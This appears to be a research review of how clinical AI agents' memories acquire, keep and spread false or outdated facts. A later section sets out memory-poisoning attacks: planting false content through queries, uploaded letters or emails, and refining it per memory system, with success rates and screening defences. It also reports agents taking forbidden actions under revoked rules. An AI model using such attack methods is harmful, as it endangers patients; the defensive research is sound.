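To limit copying, a military teaching hospital in Taipei set its software in July 2016 to block any progress note that was more than 70% similar to earlier ones. *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared the six months before this change with the 30 months after it. Copying fell from 35.7% to 23.7%, and readmissions for the same disease within 14 days fell from 3.46% to 1.5%. Deaths and length of stay did not change significantly. Doctors took longer to complete discharge summaries at first, and about a year after the change, copying rose again for a few months.

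The timing of the fall in readmissions casts doubt on whether less copying caused it. During the first 11 months of the restriction, copying fell by about nine percentage points and readmissions averaged 2.68%. Readmissions then dropped to an average of 0.86% as copying rose again. The hospital also introduced electronic medication notes in 2017, and the study had no comparison hospital, so other changes could account for much of the improvement.

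A similarity limit also does not test whether a note is accurate. A doctor could stay under the limit by rewording an outdated assessment, or exceed it by accurately describing a patient whose condition has not changed.

The Taipei hospital limited copy-paste rather than banning it, although Grattan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that "banning" copy-paste reduces readmissions but does not last. Good evidence on complete bans is lacking. Corby and colleagues consider removing the tools unworkable because so many clinicians depend on them and the function is built into operating systems. Hirschtick adds that determined users can find ways around a block. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that a ban could leave important facts scattered across hundreds of old notes, where few people would find them.

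Another approach is to let clinicians copy but show where the text came from. Tsou and colleagues recommend that record systems make copied text easy to recognise and its source, author and date easy to find. Some of Corby and colleagues' interviewees wanted this too, and suggested quotation marks or a different typeface. But labels can clutter a note, and some organisations told Tsou and colleagues that the feature slowed their systems considerably. Dean (2018) reports in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety* that Epic's software could already trace every character in a note, but very few organisations were using such tools systematically to improve documentation.

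AI documentation tools may reduce copying without a ban on it. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 US emergency departments where clinicians could use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Copied text appeared in 9.4% of the AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of the others. Clinicians chose when to use the software, so the two sets of notes may have covered different kinds of visit. The study did not measure accuracy, and newly generated text can also be wrong.

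### How far the comparison with agent memory holds

Copied notes and agent memory both reuse old statements in new situations, where the statements may not have been rechecked. The temporal errors in Portland are therefore the most relevant to memory, because they occurred when the text was not updated after the patient changed. However, their frequency can't be applied to agent memory. Intensive care patients can change within hours, whereas an agent that phones someone once a month stores facts that usually change more slowly but has fewer chances to update them.

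One difference from agent memory is that copying requires a person to act. Tsou and colleagues define it as reusing data obtained "volitionally", so each copy gives the clinician a chance to read the text again. Even so, in a survey covered by their review, 83% of dermatology residents said they had copied another author's account of a patient's history without confirming it. But the resident with the feeding tube note knew that he had copied the previous day's text, and could explain the contradiction when asked. In Polaris 3.0, no person chooses which memories to reuse, so a wrong item can return at every call without any human having seen it.

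An agent's memory also changes the wording of a note, and its paraphrase can drop words such as "possibly" or "patient reports". Copy-paste preserves the exact wording unless the clinician edits it.

Research on copied notes itself shows how paraphrase can distort a fact. In the study of missed diagnoses, copying mistakes contributed to 35.7% of the cases in which a clinician had copied notes. Dean reports the figure as a share of all 190 missed diagnoses, which makes copying appear almost 14 times as important as it was. *Copy-Pasting in Patients' Electronic Medical Records (EMRs)* (Al Bahrani and Medhi, 2023) gives 35.7% as the share of physicians' workflow that relies on copying, and elsewhere as the share of physicians who use it. A stored dose could be distorted in the same way if the agent kept "5 mg" but not whether this was the current dose, a planned dose or one the patient had stopped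 taking.

Rewording makes such errors harder to detect too. Steinkamp and colleagues found copied text by matching words, and they acknowledge that their method missed paraphrases. The Taipei hospital's filter also depended on similarity, so neither method would reliably recognise an old fact in a new sentence. Readers can sometimes spot an error in a copied note because the note contradicts itself, for example by recording a feeding tube as out in one part and in place in another. If an agent merges old and new information into one statement, the reader may not see a contradiction or be able to tell which part is old.

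Memory also has advantages. If an agent keeps a fact in only one place, a single correction can replace it, whereas the mistaken embolism survived in years of notes. An agent can also record when something happened in a way that stays accurate. MDedge's *EHR copy and paste can get physicians in trouble* gives the example of a note saying that a patient had blood in the urine "6 days ago", which becomes false when someone copies it forward. An agent could store the actual date instead, and the statement would remain true.

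These advantages depend on how designers build the memory. Each stored item needs a link to its source, and the published description of Polaris 3.0 does not mention one. The link also has to lead to the original rather than a copy. Grattan and colleagues warn that Epic's tracking may credit someone who copied a passage instead of the person who first wrote it. In the case of the mistaken embolism, a link to the first note would have shown the emergency doctor that "PE" meant a physical examination, while a link to the previous copy would have shown him only the same error.

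## How do wrong facts enter an agent's memory and stay there?

Suppose a woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, has taken warfarin for years to prevent blood clots. People on warfarin need to have regular blood tests and eat a fairly steady amount of leafy vegetables, which affect how the drug works. Her cardiologist switches her to apixaban, which requires neither. An agent that phones her every month still has "takes warfarin" in its memory.

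At the next call, the agent might remind her about a blood test she no longer needs. It might also tell her to keep taking her warfarin. If she has some left and takes it with the apixaban, she could bleed dangerously. This patient is fictional, but tests of AI systems have produced similar errors. The wrong item in this agent's memory was true when the agent stored it, but other wrong items are false from the start.

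### Misheard and invented content

An agent can store something that nobody said. The best evidence comes from AI scribes, which draft a note from a consultation, much as an agent extracts memories from a call. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes. AI models searched the 565 notes for errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each reported error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12.

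In one consultation, the patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so an agent that stored this allergy could lead them to withhold the drug.

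Mishearing cannot explain all the errors. One scribe received written transcripts instead of audio, and 21.3% of its notes still contained an error. In one consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but the note said she had applied the splint. Similarly, an agent could keep warfarin in its memory as a current medication after a cardiologist says "carry on with the warfarin, no, sorry, we're stopping that."

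The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues varied the reviewers' instructions and models, the share of faulty notes in a sample ranged from 28% to 97%. The scribes also had no access to a patient record, which would have supplied details such as names. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the 31.3% to 24.8%. In a 2025 study that Fox and colleagues cite, Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences written by a language model and found invented content in 1.47% of them. At that rate, a 30-sentence note would have roughly a one-in-three chance of containing an invention, if errors were independent. An agent's memory stores fewer statements per conversation than a note does, so its error rate per conversation may be lower. But a clinician is supposed to read and sign a scribe's note, whereas Polaris 3.0 stores memories without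 anyone's approval.

### Facts about the wrong person

An agent can also attach a true fact to the wrong person. One scribe recorded a grandmother's cancer as the mother's, and a mother's cancer usually counts for more when a doctor assesses inherited risk. All 18 errors that Fox and colleagues put in this category came from a single consultation, so they don't show how common the problem is.

This risk is probably greater for an agent that talks to patients at home, since people often mention relatives. The woman on apixaban might say that her brother can't eat much spinach because of his warfarin. If the agent drops the word "brother", it will store warfarin as her drug, even if someone had already removed the old warfarin entry.

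Software could check new items against the conversation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the scribe study, includes instructions for an AI reviewer to flag a note that, for example, attributes an uncle's medical history to the father. But as the title indicates, AI reviewers are better at checking what a note contains than at noticing what is missing. A reviewer might therefore catch the brother's warfarin but miss that the agent never stored the switch to apixaban.

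### Lost qualifiers

The scribe study also found that words such as "planned" were left out of notes. In 32 of its 618 errors, the note recorded a planned test as already done. For example, one note said the clinic had performed a heart tracing that day, when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. Another 14 errors recorded an option as an order. In one of these, a doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics and the note listed both as prescribed.

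*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "uncertainty laundering" for what happens when software turns a weakly supported statement into polished text that no longer shows any doubt. The article is a perspective piece and does not measure how often this happens. The problem may be worse in memory than in notes, because a memory is often a single short sentence. A doctor who reads "has angina" in a long note may find "awaiting stress test" a few lines below, but an agent that retrieves only "has angina" has no sign that the diagnosis is unconfirmed.

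The same error could affect the woman on warfarin. If her cardiologist says "we may move you to apixaban after your next blood test", the agent might store "takes apixaban" while she is still on warfarin, and then tell her that she no longer needs blood tests.

### Facts that go stale

An agent may fail to replace warfarin with apixaban in its memory because nobody tells it about the switch. Even if it hears about the new drug, it has to work out whether the patient still takes the old one. Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* that a new medicine may replace an existing one or be added to it. An agent with medical knowledge could infer from "She started apixaban" that she stopped warfarin, since doctors rarely want a patient to keep taking both, but it could not assume that a second blood pressure drug replaced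 the first.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems notice such unstated changes. Its 400 scenarios cover everyday life, such as a user who cycles to work and months later mentions breaking a leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. Four of the five existing memory systems scored below 10%, although all five ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by then.

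The models did worst when a question was worded as if the old fact were still true. In the simpler scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the changes when asked directly whether the old fact still held, but it corrected the mistake only 30% of the time when the question was worded this way. A patient who switched to apixaban after years on warfarin may well ask, out of habit, "Can I take ibuprofen with my warfarin?" An agent could then answer as if she were still taking warfarin, even with apixaban recorded in its memory.

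One change can also make several stored items out of date. The agent may have separate entries for the woman's next blood test, her target result and the advice about vegetables, none of which she needs any more. In scenarios with knock-on effects like these, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on direct questions fell from 92% to 69%.

Some systems try to separate current facts from outdated ones when they write to memory. Haghifam and colleagues built one that keeps superseded facts in a separate store, with the reason for each change and a link to the newer fact. If a patient switched from warfarin to apixaban, the system would move "takes warfarin" to the history and link it to apixaban, so the agent could still answer questions about past treatment. On a test with synthetic patients, the system identified 53.9% of the cases in which one fact had superseded another, compared with 28.6% for simple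 fixed rules.

A memory system that Chao and colleagues built on similar principles raised GPT-4o-mini's score on their own test from 8.7% to 68.0%. But Haghifam and colleagues ran the system on four sets of medical questions, with GPT-5 writing the answers, and it scored lowest of the eight memory systems on all four. A good score on everyday scenarios evidently does not guarantee that a system can handle medical records.

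### Why a correction may not work

An error can stay in an agent's memory after its source is corrected. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) describes an agent that reads a pharmacy record, stores the name of the drug and includes it in a summary. The pharmacy then withdraws the record, which it had filed under the wrong patient. The drug is still in the agent's memory, both as a separate item and in the summary, and the agent adds it to the patient's medication list at the next session.

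Chu tested ways of correcting an agent's memory on intensive care records, using two small language models. When the software removed everything the agent had derived from a withdrawn record, the agent never listed the withdrawn drug in 288 attempts. Replacing a dose was harder. With each model, an agent that read the current records afresh gave the new dose for all 13 patients, while agents with updated memories gave it for only eight or nine. In every miss, the model had been given the new dose but left the drug off its list. Most of these drugs had also been missing from the list before the change, so the models were often failing to compile complete lists in the first place. A follow-up experiment found no significant advantage for reading the records afresh.

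Other systems keep the old item and mark it as invalid, which preserves the history but works only if the software acts on the mark. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems with company rules that a newer rule had replaced. None reliably enforced the change in every case. Two systems returned both rules and ranked the old one first, though one did so only after the researchers switched off its default filter. Agents then took the forbidden action in more than 40% of trials. They saw the text of each rule but not the label that marked one as revoked. A clinical memory system could similarly label warfarin as "stopped" but give the agent only the text "takes warfarin".

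### Bad answers reused as examples

Errors in task memory spread differently, because the agent reuses a method rather than a fact about one patient. Suppose a nurse asks an agent which patients on the ward take an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots. The agent searches the database only for warfarin, misses a woman on apixaban, another anticoagulant, and stores its query as an example. When a surgeon asks which of tomorrow's patients take anticoagulants, the agent retrieves the example and makes the same mistake. Correcting the woman's patient memory would not fix the stored query.

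Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents do tend to follow stored examples. The more closely a new request resembled an old one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. One of the three agents they tested, EHRAgent, writes code to answer clinicians' questions from a database of health records. For each of 2,392 questions, it retrieved the four most similar examples from its memory. The researchers gave it the same 100 correct examples to start with and compared four rules for adding more:

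| Rule for adding examples | Correct answers | Examples in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Add none | 16.9% | 100 |
| Add every answer | 13.0% | 2,411 |
| Add answers that an AI judge approves | 31.4% | 1,881 |
| Add only answers that match the known solution | 38.9% | 1,012 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, while storing only correct answers more than doubled accuracy. The correct-only rule was meant to represent a human reviewer, but it used the answer key, which no hospital reviewer would have. The AI judge is a more realistic filter, and it achieved much of the gain even though it let some wrong answers through.

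To confirm that wrong examples were causing the problem, Xiong and colleagues took an agent that plans routes for a self-driving car and replaced its stored answers with correct ones. The agent retrieved the same past cases as before, but its performance improved immediately. When the agent added every answer to its memory, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened over time, as would happen if each mistake led to others. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini. Stronger models might make fewer mistakes to begin with, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also tended to follow stored examples.

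### How an error can confirm itself through the chart

Many agents both read the chart and help to write it. This creates a loop in which an agent's own mistake can come back looking like evidence:

1. The agent has "takes warfarin" in its memory and drafts a visit note that says "on warfarin for atrial fibrillation".
2. A busy clinician signs the note without noticing the error, and the note becomes part of the EHR.
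3. A month later, the agent checks its memory against the chart and finds warfarin in a recent, signed note.
4. The agent keeps the item and may now record it as confirmed by the chart.

The note adds no information, because it came from the memory. Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman takes warfarin, and that each source is right 90% of the time. If one source says she takes it, the probability rises to 90%. If a second, independent source agrees, it rises to almost 99%. But if the second source is a copy of the first, the probability should stay at 90%. An agent that treats the copy as independent will underestimate its chance of being wrong by a factor of about eight.

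Her pharmacy's record of the drugs she has collected would be a better check, because it doesn't come from the agent's memory. Another agent's summary might not be a better check, since that agent could have read the same note.

The loop can also undo a correction. If the woman tells the agent that she has stopped warfarin, the agent may delete the drug from its memory, but the signed note remains in the chart. The next time the agent extracts facts from the record, it can store warfarin again, much as the mistaken embolism could return from an old note.

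Kasneci and Kasneci warn that memory can become "silently authoritative" when software reuses a passing remark as established knowledge, and that AI output can become evidence for later systems. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens through patients' charts. Most hospitals would find it difficult to measure, because a signed note may not show which sentences came from an agent's memory.

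### A simple model of how errors build up

The number of false items in a memory depends on how fast the agent adds them and how fast someone or something removes them. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions rather than measurements. Suppose that each encounter adds an average of p false items and removes a share d of those already there. If E(n) is the expected number of false items after n encounters, then

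E(n) = (1 − d) × E(n − 1) + p

If the memory starts without errors, this gives E(n) = (p/d) × (1 − (1 − d)^n). The number of errors rises quickly at first and then levels off at p/d, where removals balance additions.

If p = 0.05 (one new false item every 20 encounters) and d = 0.02 (each encounter removes 2% of existing false items), the memory contains an average of 0.83 false items after 20 encounters and 2.5 in the long run. If each encounter removes half of the false items (d = 0.5), the long-run average is only 0.1. For a patient who gets a call every month, the average false item lasts about four years (50 encounters) in the first case and two months (two encounters) in the second.

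Halving p, the rate at which false items enter memory, reduces the number stored sooner than doubling d, the rate at which they are removed, but the long-run effect is the same. Starting from p = 0.05 and d = 0.02 per encounter, either change lowers the long-run average to 1.25 false items. After 20 encounters, however, memory holds an average of 0.42 false items if better extraction has halved p, and 0.70 if d has doubled.

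Little is known about the true value of d, but two of the studies above suggest that it could vary widely. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in their test, retrieved the outdated item 60.5% of the time when new information arrived, but flagged only 3.3% of the items it retrieved as needing an update, so it would catch about 2% of outdated items. The system built by Haghifam and colleagues caught 53.9%. The 2% and 53.9% figures are the chances of catching an outdated item when the newer fact arrives, not at each later encounter. If the agent misses the switch to apixaban on the day it is told about it, it may not get another chance until somebody mentions the drug again.

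The model also assumes that false items do not produce others. Suppose instead that each one produces an average of 0.01 new false items per encounter, for example because the agent infers from "takes warfarin" that the woman needs a blood test. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.02, the long-run number of false items doubles from 2.5 to 5. If false items produced new ones at least as fast as anyone removed them, the number would never level off. The loop through the chart could push a system in this direction by creating new items and making old ones harder to remove.

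However, a count of false items gives a harmless error about a patient's hobby the same weight as an error about an anticoagulant, which could be fatal. Patients may also correct important mistakes more readily, in which case d would be higher for those mistakes.

### LEMMA-Bench

The model does not account for whether the agent uses a false or outdated item. *MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined this with LEMMA-Bench, a test based on the real, de-identified hospital records of 91 patients. Each patient had at least eight admissions, and the records covered 5.8 years on average. Some of the 188 multiple-choice questions ask for a single fact, such as the latest result of a blood test, while others require combining results from different dates or applying guidelines from several specialties.

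The researchers compared eight existing approaches with their own system, MedCache. They wrote simplified versions of three of the memory products (Zep, MemGPT and Mem0), so the scores do not measure how well the commercial software performs. All the systems in the table used Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open-weight model.

| System | How it uses the record | Correct answers | Share of errors due to outdated facts |
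|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Gives the model the whole record in date order | 70.5% | 54.9% |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Searches for passages relevant to the question | 48.9% | 53.6% |
| Zep | Selects the 20 facts whose wording best matches the question | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| MemGPT | Keeps the latest facts and a summary of the earlier ones | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| Mem0 | Selects facts by relevance and date | 38.1% | 59.9% |
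| MDAgents | Gives the record to one or more AI "experts", depending on difficulty | 86.2% | 79.7% |
| Med-SRAF | Divides the record among AI specialists | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| ClinicalAgents | Has a model answer, then recheck the record | 91.5% | 57.2% |
| MedCache | Selects currently valid facts from the relevant specialties | 93.6% | Not given |

Outdated facts were the largest source of error for every existing system except MemGPT, which more often failed to find the fact it needed. Invented answers made up only 2.5% to 11.7% of errors. If the error figures refer to the same questions as the scores, outdated facts caused wrong answers to about 37% of all questions for Mem0, but only 11% for MDAgents and 5% for ClinicalAgents.

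In one example, the correct answer for a patient's most recent partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, was 38.6 seconds. Three systems gave 102.8 seconds, an earlier result from the same hospital stay. Doctors use this test to adjust heparin, another anticoagulant, and could wrongly reduce the dose if they relied on the older figure. One of the three was the long-context system, which had the entire record in its context, so reading the chart afresh does not guarantee that an agent will pick the current value.

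MedCache stores each fact with its date, its source and the period for which it is valid. For the woman on apixaban, the validity period for warfarin would end on the day she stopped taking it. MedCache then groups the facts by medical specialty, and a fact can belong to more than one. When a question arrives, a small classifier chooses which specialties' facts to give the model.

Giving the model less information improved its answers, provided that the software chose the information well. On a subset of 128 questions, the model answered 121 correctly (94.5%) when a classifier chose which specialties to read from, and 110 (85.9%) when it received the full memory. With the classifier, it read only 17% of that memory. When the software instead chose specialties by matching words or meanings, accuracy was only 68.0% to 69.5%. The classifier's job was easier than it would be in practice, because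 the same list determined both where each fact was stored and which specialty counted as the right choice.

Removing the rules about validity periods reduced MedCache's overall accuracy from 92.0% (in a rerun of the test) to 84.0%. Almost all the loss was in questions about changes over time and questions about single facts. Removing the classifier reduced accuracy even more, to 76.6%. Tracking what is current clearly helped MedCache, but so did finding the right part of the record.

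MedCache answered only four more of the 188 questions correctly than the next best system (93.6% versus 91.5%). Comparisons with long context, Zep and Mem0 are uncertain because their scores do not match any whole number of correct answers out of 188, so they may be averages or come from a different set of questions. With Mistral-24B, another open-weight model, MedCache was no more accurate than a version that gave the model all the patient's relevant specialties.

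On two other tests, which used shorter and tidier medical notes, MedCache scored lower than giving the model the whole record (63.2% against 75.2% on one, and 44.0% against 82.3% on the other). Adding documents about other patients made the whole-record approach much less accurate, but filtering them out by patient identity restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Selecting facts is therefore most useful when a long record contains many old values for the same thing, as hospital records often do. All the LEMMA-Bench records came from one collection, and multiple-choice questions give a system a short list of possible answers that it would not have in a clinic.

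### MedMemoryBench

LEMMA-Bench supplies a finished record, but a real agent's memory grows with each conversation. MedMemoryBench, by Wang and colleagues, therefore tests systems as they accumulate memories. It simulates about 2,000 conversations with a doctor, spread over a year, for 20 synthetic patients with chronic diseases. After every ten conversations, the system answers questions using only what it has received so far. The benchmark has 1,939 questions in total. Doctors employed by Ant checked the patients' histories, the conversations and the answers.

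Wang and colleagues also ran a version with about 200 extra conversations per patient. In some of these, the patient asks general questions, such as how to avoid flu. In others, the patient asks about a parent, spouse or child with a different set of illnesses and medicines. All 13 systems became less accurate:

| System | Patient's own conversations only | With general and family questions |
|---|---|---|
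| Full-history baseline | 51.6% | 38.8% |
| Letta | 51.2% | 41.6% |
| MemOS | 48.2% | 41.0% |
| A-Mem | 44.8% | 29.3% |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 42.2% | 40.8% |
| Mem0 | 39.2% | 35.8% |

The full-history baseline may have lost accuracy because the extra conversations pushed relevant ones out of the model's input, rather than because they confused the model. Each patient's own conversations came to about a million tokens (word fragments), but the model could receive only 128,000 at a time. Some of the other systems also lost a lot of accuracy, and this cannot be the whole explanation for them because they stored selected information or searched for it. The results do not show how much of the decline came from questions about relatives and how much from general ones, or how often a system stored a relative's illness as the patient's.

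Of the wrong answers examined from three of the systems, about 40% followed a failure to retrieve the necessary facts, and about 20% used a fact from the wrong time. Outdated facts were a smaller problem than in LEMMA-Bench, perhaps because hospital records contain so many repeated measurements. Depending on the system, between 60% and 92% of wrong answers were confident statements rather than refusals to answer.

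Some questions tested whether a system would consider an allergy or another personal risk the patient had mentioned earlier. Letta, one of the most accurate systems overall, answered 60 of 87 such questions correctly. These questions covered only five of the 20 patients.

The main results used GPT-5.1 to answer the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 to judge many of the answers. Human reviewers agreed with the judge in 87.5% of a sample of 200. With Qwen3-235B answering instead, the full-history baseline fell by a similar amount, from 47.5% to 38.5%. Newer models may do better, and the choice of model can change whether a memory system helps. Haghifam and colleagues tested their memory system on about a quarter of the same questions. It scored 37.4% against 30.5% for the raw history with a small Qwen model, but 52.9% against 63.2% with GPT-5, even though the raw history was too long to fit in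 full for two-thirds of the questions.

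## Can someone deliberately corrupt what the agent remembers?

Yes, researchers have done it in tests. They planted false content in the memories of many agents, including one that answers questions from hospital records, and the agents acted on it in later sessions. Planted content persists in the same ways as an accidental error, but an attacker chooses what it says. The success rate against a working clinical system is much less certain, because most tests involved office work, coding or household tasks.

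### Who could plant content, and what it could change

An attacker can corrupt the agent's memory without breaking into the database. In the studies below, the attacker generally cannot read or edit the memory and relies on the agent to write to it. A member of staff with an ordinary login could make requests that the agent saves as misleading examples. A patient could upload a letter that contains false statements, perhaps without knowing that someone has altered it. Somebody outside the organisation could send a message that the agent reads while sorting an inbox. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) distinguishes insiders, who know colleagues' names and current projects, from outsiders, who have only public information. Insiders can make false content more convincing, and in a hospital they would include contractors and suppliers.

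The possible damage depends on which memory the planted content reaches. In patient memory, a false item could hide an allergy, change a dose or send a referral to the wrong clinic. In a shared task memory, a misleading example could make the agent fetch one patient's results when a clinician asks about another. Planted content could also make the agent send records to an outsider.

The delay between planting a false memory and its effect makes an attack hard to trace. Suppose an agent reads an altered letter in March and wrongly records that a patient no longer takes an anticoagulant. In June, it leaves the drug off a list for her surgeon. A reviewer of the June session will find no letter and nothing odd in the surgeon's request, and the March session will show no harm. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao et al., 2026) points out that a check on a single session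 cannot detect both the planting and the effect.

By June, the agent may also have merged the item into a summary or stored new items based on it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed one planted item through later sessions in each of five memory systems. In 18% to 40% of the sessions where planted content resurfaced, at least some of it came from entries the system had since written or rewritten. An investigator who deleted only the original entry would have missed these.

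### The 2025 finding and its retest on a health record agent

Some earlier attacks required direct write access to the memory store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) showed that an attacker could succeed just by sending the agent requests. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha et al., 2026) quotes success rates for this attack of over 95% for getting the attacker's content stored and, on most datasets, over 70% for producing the wrong result the attacker wanted.

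Sunil and colleagues suspected that these figures depended on a nearly empty memory, and in January 2026 they published a retest. Their agent answers clinicians' questions from a database of intensive care records, and all its users share one task memory. The attack aimed to make the agent answer a question about one patient with another patient's data. It succeeded at these rates:

| Legitimate entries in memory | Planted entries | Most entries retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
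|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

A few legitimate entries made a large difference because they competed with the planted ones for three places in the model's input. Doubling the number of planted entries had no significant effect while the limit stayed at three. When the limit rose to ten, all six legitimate entries and all four planted ones fit, and the attack worked more often.

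Sunil and colleagues infer that an attack on a real hospital system, which would hold far more entries, would be very difficult. Their test is too small to establish this. It used one pair of patients, one question about the length of an intensive care stay, and 50 variants of the attack. Both models were small and are now old. Several of the reported percentages do not match any whole number out of 50, so some attempts may be missing from the results.

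The total number of entries may also matter less than how many resemble the clinician's question. Two of the six legitimate entries concerned the targeted patient, and a newly admitted patient might have none. The agent chose entries by counting the letters that differed from the question, which put planted entries at a disadvantage because they contained a second patient's number. Many memory systems search by meaning instead, which might not favour the legitimate entries in the same way.

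### Tests of newer agents

Larger studies from 2026 show that newer models have not removed the problem. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of two general-purpose agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models, including GPT-5.5. In each case, the agent encountered false content during one task and received a harmless request in a later session. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the content, recalled it, followed it and caused a specified external effect, such as sending information to the wrong recipient.

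On average, the false content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3%. Every combination of agent and model was susceptible, with success rates from 34% to 65% across the 24 configurations. Agents recalled the content in 76.1% of cases but followed it in only 53.7%, so more attacks failed because the model didn't follow what it recalled than failed at any earlier stage. The cases came from coding and science, daily life and office work. The researchers ran each case once per configuration. They also assumed that the false content had already reached the agent, so the 50.3% does not estimate how often a real attacker would succeed.

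*MemoryDojo* is a better test of whether a well-filled memory protects an agent, because Sunil and colleagues used only six entries. Yang and colleagues first loaded each memory with about 48 ordinary conversations, then planted one item and had the agent carry out tasks in banking, travel and office work. In all five memory systems, the item affected fewer later tasks than it did without the earlier conversations. In one system, Letta, it affected none. In the other four, it affected only 1.5% to 5.3% of tasks, but it changed the agent's behaviour at least once in 13% to 45% of runs.

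Attackers can also adapt the planted text to the memory system. In shorter runs without the added conversations, Yang and colleagues used a second model to refine the text for each system. The share of runs affected rose in all five systems, including from 17% to 51% in Letta.

Uploaded documents are a particular concern in healthcare, where patients bring letters and test results from elsewhere. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models with 700 pairs, each combining a document, such as a news article, legal filing or scientific paper, with a false memory about the user. When the models controlled their own memory, the rate at which they stored false items meant to influence conversations ranged from 64% of attempts (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 99.8% (GPT-5.5). For items meant to change an agent's actions, the rate ranged from 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6)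 to 97% (GPT-5.4).

Pulipaka and colleagues also estimated how often the whole attack would succeed, from the document to the effect in a later session. When the later request was on a related subject, the estimate was 41% to 74% for conversations and 3% to 66% for actions, depending on the model. When the request was unrelated, the estimate was at most 5%. A false item about a drug would therefore mostly go unused until somebody asked about something related, such as that drug, when it could do the most harm.

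The same researchers tried 25 attacks on the live websites of each of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false item 24 times, and Kimi stored it 22 times. The researchers picked attacks that had already worked in their main tests, so these are not general success rates, but they show that the problem exists outside the laboratory.

Torres and colleagues tested whether messages from outside could corrupt an agent's memory. They simulated an office assistant that reads emails and calendar invitations, using five memory designs and four models, and filled its memory with the events of an invented working week. Across 16 scenarios, the agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. Agents using ExpeL, which stores examples of past tasks instead of facts, were the least likely to act on it. Torres and colleagues think this is because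 the agent treats an example as less authoritative than a fact.

How an agent writes and retrieves memories can affect its risk. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,240 cases on the agents OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes stored the planted content in 67% of cases on average and OpenClaw in 34%. Stored content then affected a later session 65% of the time in Hermes and 17% in OpenClaw. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it. Like Hermes, Polaris 3.0 loaded all of a patient's memories at every call.

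However, OpenClaw's advantage may not be general. In Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks on built-in memory succeeded in 52% of cases for OpenClaw and 53% for Hermes, averaged over the three models. A hospital could not assume that a cautious memory design would stay safe if it changed models.

### Real incidents

Dash and colleagues cite reports of memory poisoning involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. None of these is a clinical service, and none of the studies described here reports that a poisoned memory has harmed a patient. This is only weak evidence that no patient has been harmed this way. A hospital might attribute a wrong dose or a misdirected referral to an ordinary mistake, particularly if its agent did not record where each memory came from.

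### Screening what the agent stores

The most direct defence is to check each item before the agent stores it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested this with 1,227 cases and ten models. Some attacks used a single false item. Others spread the false content over several items that looked harmless separately, or used a dormant item that had no effect until a particular situation arose. Without any defence, planted content changed the answer in 62.6% of cases overall. The results for a selection of defences were as follows:

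| Defence | Single false item | Content split over several items | Dormant item | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Check each new item for consistency before storing it | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Ask an AI judge before storing each item | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Favour reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
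| Filter out unusual items | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
| Combine several defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check stopped most single false items but missed many of the others. A check that examines items one at a time cannot detect what several items imply together, or how one item will affect a future situation. Combining defences at different stages reduced the overall rate to 10.7% with little loss of accuracy.

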